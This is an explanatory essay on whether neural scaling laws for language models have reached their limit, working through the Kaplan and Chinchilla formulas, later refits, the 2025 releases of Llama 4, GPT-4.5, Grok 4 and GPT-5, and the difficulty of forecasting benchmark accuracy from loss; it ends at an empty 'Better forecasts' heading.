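# Have Neural Scaling Laws Reached Their Limit? The Evidence, and the Argument That They Reflect the Structure of Data

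## What is a neural scaling law, and what would count as its end?

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the size of the network, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. The best-known laws concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers find these laws by training many small models, measuring how the error falls as these quantities increase, and fitting a curve to the results. If the curve continues for larger models, a company can use it to estimate how well a much more expensive model will predict text before paying to train it.

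AI developers have relied on these curves since about 2020 to justify ever larger training runs. After several disappointing releases in 2025, some researchers, including Jeremy Howard, said the era of scaling laws was ending. Others replied that the laws reflect a structure in the data, so the curve continues as long as the supply of data does. People in this dispute often mean different things by "the end", and distinguishing the meanings takes a little mathematics.

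### Loss, and what lowers it

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model's overall loss is the average over text it has not seen, and lower is better. An average of 1.94 means that the correct token typically had a probability of about 14 percent.

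No model can reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a reader who knows every novel ever written cannot be sure of the next heroine's name. The loss from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, and only this part falls with scale.

The loss falls as three quantities grow. The model's size, N, is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common approximation is C = 6ND, because for each parameter, processing a token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

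A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a basic scaling law as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the irreducible loss and C can stand for model size, data or compute. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as C grows. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss, A·C^(−α), is a straight line with slope −α. The total loss flattens as it approaches L∞ even when the law holds perfectly, so a flattening plot of total loss is little evidence that the law has failed. The text treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

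### What Kaplan and Hoffmann measured

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces power laws in machine learning back to 1993 and credits the name "scaling laws" to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss fell as a power of each input, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and about 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The network's proportions, such as its depth and width, hardly mattered.

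Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the straight lines, but they expected one eventually, since language is never fully predictable. They also calculated where their equations had to fail. Their recipe for using a larger compute budget put most of it into a bigger model and added new data slowly. At about 10,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10^23 operations, the loss predicted by their compute law would fall below the lowest loss their data law allowed. They said this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Developers reached budgets of that order within two years, and it was the recipe that failed.

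The new recipe came from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's results had suggested a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute as for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent.

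Later work explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its causes one at a time, tracking the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. On one dataset, the exponent began at 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the computation in the model's last layer, to 0.60 when they also shortened the warm-up phase at the start of training, and to 0.50, Hoffmann's value, when they also tuned the training settings separately for each model size. The schedule by which the learning rate declines during training, which Hoffmann's team had suspected, mattered little. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the gap to a related omission. Kaplan's team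 left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a big one.

This history is relevant to later claims that the curve has bent. An exponent measured on small models can be wrong because of bookkeeping and tuning, and the resulting error at large scale is easy to mistake for a change in the law.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined Hoffmann's analysis under various perturbations and confirmed it. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas Gopher was trained on roughly one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the rule is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run.

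### The Chinchilla formula in numbers

Besides their advice on budgets, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss itself, and its form is still the usual basis for scaling laws in pretraining:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor of the text would have. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, since even with perfect training, a network with N parameters can only approximate that ideal predictor. B/D^b is the loss added by finite training, since the model is trained on only D tokens and takes a limited number of learning steps. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

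For Chinchilla, with N at 70 billion and D at 1.4 trillion, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163. Adding these to the irreducible loss of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.937. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, to 221 billion and 4.4 trillion. The penalties shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.865. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the total loss by less than 4 percent, although it removes 29 percent of the reducible part.

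The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's figures and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed. Rounding added further error, because writing the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. With the unrounded constants, Chinchilla's loss comes out at about 1.92 instead of 1.94. The original fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gives about 20, which matches the ratio the team used for Chinchilla.

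Here is the same exercise with both sets of constants, always splitting the extra compute evenly:

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
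| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 1.863 |

With the original constants, the successive tenfold steps lower the loss by 0.072, 0.051 and 0.036. With the refit, they lower it by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023. These shrinking gains follow from the law itself. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that power laws bring "diminishing returns with increasing scale". Pearce and Song put the exponent linking reducible loss to optimally allocated compute at 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about fifty times the compute. A slightly better predictor of text from ten times the compute is therefore what the formula predicts. To show that the law had failed, one would have to find a loss higher than the formula gives for that model size and amount of data.

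The two fits also give different estimates of how much further loss can fall. At Chinchilla's scale, the reducible loss is 0.247 with the original constants and 0.157 with the refit. A model with a loss of 1.82 would have almost no reducible loss left under the refit, but about half as much as Chinchilla under the original fit.

### Four meanings of "scaling is over"

The strongest version of the claim is that **the curve bends**, meaning that the loss stops following the formula even though model and data both keep growing. Showing this would take a series of well-tuned training runs whose losses exceed the prediction by more than the fit's uncertainty, and by a margin that widens with scale. All the losses would have to be measured on the same test text, tokenized the same way, because changing either shifts the numbers. Public disappointment with a product doesn't provide these measurements.

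A bend is hard to establish even with the data. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each by the standard method. It then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest compute in each set. Depending on the set, the forecasts differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Imperfect fitting explains only some of that spread. On artificial data, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75. So when a large run misses a forecast made from much smaller ones, another curve that fit the small runs equally well may have predicted the result correctly.

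The formula can also be slightly wrong without scaling having stopped. It adds a penalty for model size to a penalty for data as though neither affected the other. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how the two interact and found that the simple sum is least accurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. The paper raises the sum to a power, which adds one constant to the formula. For the largest runs in its own experiments, this cut the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. In a second collection of runs, the error at the largest scales fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in compute brings a gain of less than 5 percent, so the choice of formula alone could make a run that scaled as expected look like a failure, or hide a real failure.

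Some curvature is likely. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in the line of best loss against compute and left it for future work. One possible cause is that training text is a mixture. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) considers the case in which each kind of text has its own exponent. The gains from the kinds that models learn fast soon run out, and the loss then depends mainly on the kinds they learn slowly. The combined line gets shallower although every component still follows a power law. That would be a bend in the sense used here, and forecasts based on the steeper slope would be too optimistic, but the loss would keep falling. Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, a newsletter essay from late 2024, relayed reports from inside the laboratories that the curves were starting to bend slightly and that more spending was straightening them out. It gave no figures, so it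 is weak evidence for either side.

A different claim is that **an input runs out**. In this case the formula still holds and predicts the effect of the shortage. If the data stays at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty stays at 0.163, so on the original constants even an infinitely large model cannot get below a loss of 1.853. Ten times the compute gives a loss of 1.891 if the increase goes to parameters alone, compared with 1.865 if it is split evenly between parameters and data. Evidence for this claim would be a loss that levels off about where the formula puts it for a fixed D, then falls again once developers find fresh text of similar quality. The last row of the table calls for 44 trillion tokens, which is why the supply of human writing matters. Chips and electricity can run short too, but that shortage keeps developers from scaling further and does not change the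 loss of the models they do train. In late 2024 Interconnects described such physical limits as the biggest obstacle to testing the laws further.

**The gains may also cost too much.** Each tenfold step costs roughly ten times as much as the one before and, in the worked example, reduces loss by only about 70 percent as much. At some point a sensible company stops, even if it has the text and the chips. We would then expect developers to skip training runs they could carry out, or withdraw a large model because serving it is too expensive, and move the money to other methods, while measured losses stay on the curve. Loss figures cannot settle this claim because it depends on prices and on what customers will pay. It is also the claim most likely to stop being true, since a run that isn't worth the money this year may be worth it when computing gets cheaper.

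Finally, **lower loss may stop bringing greater ability**. Customers want working programs and correct answers, but the scaling law predicts only loss. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep translating into better performance on language tasks, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that extending the laws to such tasks has proved harder than predicting loss. A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. From Gopher's parameters and tokens, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.993, only 0.057 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. (Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, which may have included some of the test questions.) A series of pretrained models would support the claim that lower loss has stopped helping if their loss kept falling while their scores stayed flat on tests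 hard enough to leave room for improvement.

Such a comparison has to use models as they are straight after pretraining, because a model's ability can improve later without its pretraining loss falling further. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Developers can also let a model reason for longer, which uses more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. Neither appears in the Chinchilla formula. Improvement from these methods is therefore not evidence that the pretraining curve still holds. A chatbot can also disappoint because of the later stages, even if its pretraining loss matched the forecast exactly.

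## What did Jeremy Howard claim, and do the releases of 2025 bear it out?

Jeremy Howard is a machine-learning researcher and teacher who has spent much of his career getting good results from modest computers. In *The End of Finetuning*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Howard, the hosts call this "the mission of doing more deep learning with less". He co-founded fast.ai, known for its free deep learning course, and invented ULMFiT, a 2018 method that trains a language model on general text and then adapts it to a particular task. His research group, Answer.AI, has the same aim. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, its first project let people train a 70-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer with two gaming graphics cards.

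When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Howard wrote in a three-sentence post that "the era of the scaling 'law' is coming to a close" and guessed that "every lab will have their Llama 4 moment". Llama 4 was a family of models that Meta had released in April to general disappointment. Howard added that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had already had its moment and that OpenAI had just had its own. Zvi Mowshowitz included the post in a long collection of reactions in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, where his only comment was "again, what a shock", next to Howard's name. Howard gave no figures and did not explain in what sense the era was ending.

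In late 2023, long before GPT-5, Howard said that large language models were "not a path to ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He said that they were getting slower and more expensive, and that people found more limitations as they used them more. As an example, he said that models failed badly at puzzles that require trying a step and then undoing it, unless something similar was in their training data.

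He went further in a March 2026 interview, excerpted in *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*. He said that a language model interpolates, meaning it combines things already in its training text. Howard grants that this can accomplish a lot because the text covers so much, and he says that a model types about 90 percent of his new code. But he compares a model to a curve fitted through points on a graph, which can shoot off in any direction beyond the last point. Several times a day, he said, a model that had seemed brilliant became "worse than stupid" once his research moved beyond familiar material. He also discussed a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) that Anthropic had its model Claude write without access to existing compiler code. Howard objected that LLVM, the framework behind many compilers, had appeared many times in Claude's training data.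 The new compiler repeated a design choice that LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now considers a mistake and had not seen in any other compiler.

All of this could be true without any scaling law failing, because loss could follow the curve while models stayed poor at problems unlike anything in their training text. Howard's reasons therefore mostly concern the claim that lower loss may stop making models more capable, and they are hard to test. One commenter under the excerpts asked what is left outside the training data if any recombination of everything people have written counts as inside. Unless Howard can say in advance which problems lie outside, he can explain any failure afterwards by saying the problem lay outside the data. Another commenter thought models could not reach as far beyond their data as some people can, but could reach further than they did three years earlier.

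Howard does not think AI has stopped improving. In June 2026 he criticised Anthropic for using its best model in its own frontier research, arguing that this moves the frontier forward.

### Llama 4

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, and previewed a far larger one, Behemoth, which it was still training. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta called Maverick the best model of its class for text and images, and claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests.

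All three are mixtures of experts, networks that contain many sub-networks and send each token through only some of them. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. N in the approximation C = 6ND counts only these active parameters, because the rest aren't used in the computation for that token. Maverick was trained on 22 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion, or 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

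The table repeats the calculation for the other two models. The inputs come from Meta's announcement and its model card, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces. The compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train AI models. The token count for that model is calculated from the compute figure. The scores are for the models straight after pretraining. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems.

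| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 85.2 | 53.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | about 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 79.6 | 50.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 85.5 | 61.2 |
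| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | over 30 trillion | about 5.2 × 10^25 | – | – |

Maverick had about a seventeenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and Scout about a ninth. As a rough check, Meta's model card lists 2.38 million GPU-hours for Maverick. Even at 390 trillion operations per second per chip, the speed Meta reports for Behemoth, that is only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

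So the Llama 4 models released in April 2025 were trained with much less compute than Meta's best model of the year before, and their results cannot show what happens when a developer scales up. Maverick still beat Llama 3.1 405B on four of the model card's five text tests, losing only on TydiQA, a multilingual one. Some of that improvement came from Behemoth, because Meta trained Maverick partly to imitate the larger model's predictions, and the figure of 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick leaves out Behemoth's computation. Scout used nearly twice Maverick's compute but had far fewer total parameters, and it scored lower on all five tests, so training compute alone is a poor guide to quality when models differ this much in design.

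Behemoth comes closer to being a test, but it uses only a little over a third more compute than Llama 3.1 405B. With the Chinchilla exponents, that increase removes about 5 percent of the reducible loss, which few users would notice. Meta could probably have used more compute. A commenter in the forum discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* had expected Meta to train Behemoth on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but it used 32,000. At Meta's reported speed, 32,000 chips would finish the run in about seven weeks.

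Meta never released Behemoth. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says in *Llama 4* that the company abandoned it because it performed poorly. If so, this gives some support to the claim that the gains cost too much, although a badly executed training run could also explain the poor performance. We can't tell whether Behemoth's loss departed from the scaling curve, because Meta published no loss to compare with a forecast.

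Andriy Burkov, an author of machine-learning textbooks, drew a much broader conclusion on the day of the release. Marcus quotes him in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* as saying that even 30 trillion tokens and 2 trillion parameters had not made a non-reasoning model better than smaller reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to work through a problem before answering. "Model and data size scaling are over," Burkov wrote. But his comparison varies both size and reasoning training. It is good evidence for reasoning training, but testing whether size still helps would require comparing models of different sizes that had the same later training. Also, nobody outside Meta could use the 2-trillion-parameter model on the day he wrote.

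### GPT-4.5

Of the four releases, GPT-4.5 comes closest to a real test of scale. OpenAI launched it on 27 February 2025, and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that the model's capabilities already lagged behind those of competitors. In its launch document, OpenAI (2025) called GPT-4.5 "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and said that it took pretraining further than GPT-4o, the company's main model of 2024. OpenAI did not disclose the number of parameters or the amount of training data.

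GPT-4.5's name suggests that it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, since OpenAI staff have said that each whole version number stands for about a hundredfold increase. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's list has a much lower figure, 6.4 × 10^25, or three times its estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch inferred that figure from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so using it to test whether compute still improves benchmark scores would be circular.

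The most direct evidence about loss is a recorded discussion among the people who trained GPT-4.5, quoted at length in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*. One of them said that the loss on test text had been predictable throughout the GPT series, and that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". They preferred to measure loss on OpenAI's internal code because it has never been public, so a model can't score well by having memorised it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also said that GPT-4.5 performed as well as expected from ten times the compute. "GPT 4.5 really is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm," he said in an interview reported in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*.

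These people had built the model and wanted it to succeed, and they published no curve that outsiders could check. Still, their statements are evidence against a bend in the scaling curve, and nobody has produced a measured loss for GPT-4.5 that shows one. Lockwood, who quotes them, calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" because of its price and the public's indifference, but neither is a variable in those laws.

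The same discussion gives mild support to the claim that an input runs out. One participant said the team had been limited mainly by compute up to GPT-4, but was "much more data bound" for some kinds of data from GPT-4.5 onwards. The team expected to make up for this by finding ways to learn more from the same text, in gains of 10 or 20 percent at a time.

Ability rose with scale. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* lists some of the results. GPT-4.5 gave made-up answers 37.1 percent of the time on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 61.8 percent for GPT-4o. On a coding test from the makers of Aider, it scored 45 percent, compared with 23.1 percent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small OpenAI model with reasoning training, scored 60.4 percent on the same test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 percent even without its reasoning mode.

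To see whether such gains were as large as ten times the compute should bring, tmychow fitted a trend of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so their methods were probably similar and most of the difference in their scores should come from compute. GPT-4.5 scores on or above the extended trend. This evidence is useful but imperfect, because, as a reader pointed out under the essay, post-training has become more effective over the generations and may target the benchmarks more directly, so some of GPT-4.5's score may not come from pretraining.

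GPT-4.5 disappointed people partly because they were comparing it with more recent models than GPT-4. GPT-4 had come straight after GPT-3.5, so people saw the whole jump at once, but between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 OpenAI had released two years' worth of improved versions and its first reasoning models. The price added to the disappointment. By Lockwood's figures, developers paid $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's own launch video showed the model losing to o3-mini, which cost about a fiftieth as much. Six weeks later the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

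Burkov cited GPT-4.5 as further evidence. Without reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, he wrote in a passage that Willison reproduces, "increasing its size no longer provides benefits". That claim is too strong, because GPT-4.5 was clearly better than the smaller GPT-4o, and neither had reasoning training. Burkov also argued that reinforcement learning works only where someone can score the answer, and this part of his case is stronger. At first this meant mathematics, logic and code, but more recently it has included factual questions that a model can research by searching. If pretraining has become too expensive to push further, models may improve quickly in those fields and slowly elsewhere. Burkov advised companies working in other fields to start building their own datasets, because general models would no longer catch up with them.

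GPT-4.5 is good evidence that the gains cost too much at 2025 prices. It is also evidence, though weaker, that the scaling curve still held and was still linked to ability.

### Grok 4

Howard's post mentions "Grok" without a version number. He may have meant Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, or Grok 4, which it released in July. The difference matters because Grok 3 was the big step in pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, the largest figure in its list and about 15 times that of Grok 2 and 22 times that of GPT-4.

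Grok 4 is harder to classify. xAI presented it mainly as an advance in reinforcement learning, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article from later in 2025, describes it as pretrained on more data than any earlier model. The article cites estimates of its compute ranging from about 10^26 to 10^27 operations and calls the upper one dubious. Epoch AI puts the cost of training at around $500 million. None of these figures separates pretraining from reinforcement learning. If most of the additional compute went into reinforcement learning, even a complete failure would have provided no evidence about the pretraining curve.

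When GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, Grok 4 still had a significant lead on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, according to the news report *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025). But xAI arguably got little for its money. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that xAI "kind of tried to brute force" its way to a result while its rivals refined their methods. Grok 4 therefore lends some support to the claim about cost, but a company with better methods might have got more out of the same budget.

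### GPT-5

Under OpenAI's convention, GPT-5 should have used about a hundred times GPT-4's compute, on the order of 10^27 operations, but it used far less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. This is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the numbers, but it is consistent with GPT-5's much lower price, from which Towards AI's *TAI #165* infers that GPT-5 is probably a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

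Epoch AI explains the choice by how much performance each extra dollar bought. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. New reasoning methods then let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. Epoch warns that the factor of ten is rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

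OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 or an even larger model, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a large model takes many slow and expensive experiments, and someone has to design the tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been waiting for a "GPT-5" since 2023. Epoch's figures cover only the final training run. The total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

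GPT-5's test results were better than its reception. It scored 74.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 69.1 percent for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. Its error rate on one test of factual accuracy was about 1 percent, against 5.7 percent for o3, and it scored 95.2 percent, against 55, on a test of finding details in very long documents. Many people who tried GPT-5 did not see these improvements. It was several models under one name, and an automatic router chose between them. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted by Willison (2025), noted that the version that reasoned most ranked first on an independent index, while the one that reasoned least ranked below the older GPT-4.1.

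GPT-5 provides little evidence either way about whether more pretraining compute still helps, because it was trained with less compute and its improvements came from later training. OpenAI chose a model that was cheap to run. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the company was short of chips and could have built "another giant model", but that it would have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it.

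### Marcus's argument and the replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, sees these releases as a single failed experiment. Eight days before GPT-4.5 appeared, he wrote in Fortune (2025) that about half a trillion dollars had gone into the premise that more data and more chips would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match a person at any mental task. When GPT-4.5 came out, he observed in *Hot take GPT 4.5 is a nothing burger* that false statements and silly mistakes persisted despite another increase in scale, as they had with Grok 3. In *GPT-5 hot take* he wrote that the new model was "not the huge leap forward people long expected". He told the Financial Times that GPT-5 had been the "central icon of the entire scaling approach", and that the approach had not worked.

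The releases of 2025 give Howard's claim considerable support. Between February and August, some of the richest companies in the world released models that many experienced users found good but not a leap forward, though each company had strong reasons to show one. The models also made familiar kinds of mistakes. Someone who believed in 2022 that models lacked only scale should have expected a different result.

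But Marcus is attacking the scaling hypothesis, the forecast that scale alone will produce AGI. A scaling law predicts only the loss, and it predicts that large increases in compute will reduce the loss only slightly. Marcus could therefore be right about AGI even if every training run's loss matched the prediction. With ten times the compute, GPT-4.5 made up considerably fewer of its answers on SimpleQA but still more than a third, which fits both his view and the scaling laws.

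Mowshowitz responds to the wider verdict on GPT-5 in a second essay, *GPT-5*. He concedes that OpenAI botched the launch and overhyped the model, and that the step up from o3 was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He blames much of the disappointment on the name. People judged GPT-5 as though OpenAI had scaled up its compute and spent a fortune on it, when the company had mostly made its existing methods more efficient. They also compared it with o3, which was only months old, and forgot how weak the original GPT-4 had been. Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who judged that the improvement between April 2024 and April 2025 was larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

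Ball's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI stopped improving in 2025, but it gives less support to the scaling law. Much of the improvement Ball describes came from reasoning models, and so from reinforcement learning and inference compute. If most of the improvement now came from these, Howard could fairly reply that the era of competing through ever larger pretraining runs was indeed ending.

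Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, argues that the companies had simply run out of chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for some three months. The chips of 2025 are about three times as good, so a hundredfold larger run of the same length would need around 800,000 of them. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025, and it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Even a run of 10^27 operations would have tied up about half of them for three months, which You calls "pretty irresponsible". A hundredfold step every two years means ten times the computing capacity each year, and You considers that unrealistic. (You's comments appear in Transformer, whose author also copy-edited the Epoch article on GPT-5, so the two are not independent accounts.)

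Sceptics can reply that OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5, which was trained with ten times GPT-4's compute, the reasoning training that made o3 so strong, but withdrew it instead. If GPT-4.5 was too slow or too expensive for that, then those are drawbacks of scaling up, and OpenAI, which knew its own loss curves, judged that they outweighed the benefits. This is the best argument for Howard's side from the releases of 2025. It supports the claim that the gains cost too much, and it is consistent with his 2023 complaint that models were growing slower and more expensive.

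It does not show that the law itself was failing, and the balance of costs it relies on was unlikely to last. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and was only on hold until reasoning training also brought the usual diminishing returns. Epoch AI expected that to happen soon. Reasoning training had been cheap to expand because it started as a small part of the budget. By one estimate, it was growing tenfold every four months. Epoch calculated that at that pace, tripling it would soon cost about as much as tripling the whole training run.

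## Does lower loss still bring greater ability, at a price worth paying?

Complaints about the 2025 releases concerned what the models could do, but a scaling law predicts only the loss, which is an average over every token in the test text. Most of those tokens have little to do with solving problems. A worked math solution contains many words and symbols that any fluent model can guess, and a few that determine the next step. Predicting those few more accurately barely lowers the average loss. Benchmarks usually count only the final answer, so a model can improve on a hard problem for a long time and still score zero.

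### From compute to loss to accuracy

To forecast a score, researchers usually work in two stages. They fit loss to compute, as Kaplan and Hoffmann did. Then they take models whose loss and score they have measured and fit a second curve through those points, often the S-shaped logistic curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is the most a model can score above b. L₀ is the loss at which the model has achieved half of that gain, and k sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. The compute curve predicts a model's loss before anyone trains it, and the logistic curve converts that loss into a score. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), Meta forecast Llama 3's scores this way, but used the loss on the benchmark's correct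 answers instead of on general text.

Accuracy is much harder to predict from loss than loss is from compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025, Findings of EMNLP) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores follow loss, plotting accuracy against loss for each task and sorting the plots by eye. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely around a rising trend, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden jump.

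The 39 percent figure is the share of tasks on which a forecast would have worked. Better models scored higher on a larger share, because scores also rose on the noisy tasks and on those with a sudden jump, which is hard to forecast but is still an improvement. Only the tasks on which scores fell count directly against the idea that lower loss helps, since flat scores may just mean that every model tested was too small for the task.

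Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless choices, such as which text is used to measure the loss, can change the pattern. They compared models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, two large public text collections. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, both groups lay on the same curve when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 looked much better, even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same switch reversed which training text seemed better.

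Results also depend on how a task is tested. Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide, a separate public collection of models, and three of these behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the earlier study, which offered fewer answer choices, but rose cleanly in DataDecide. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and scatter. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. The researchers excluded one test because the software had counted wrong answers as correct. Some of the disorder therefore comes from poor measurement, and the researchers acknowledge that better techniques may remove it.

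### Better forecasts

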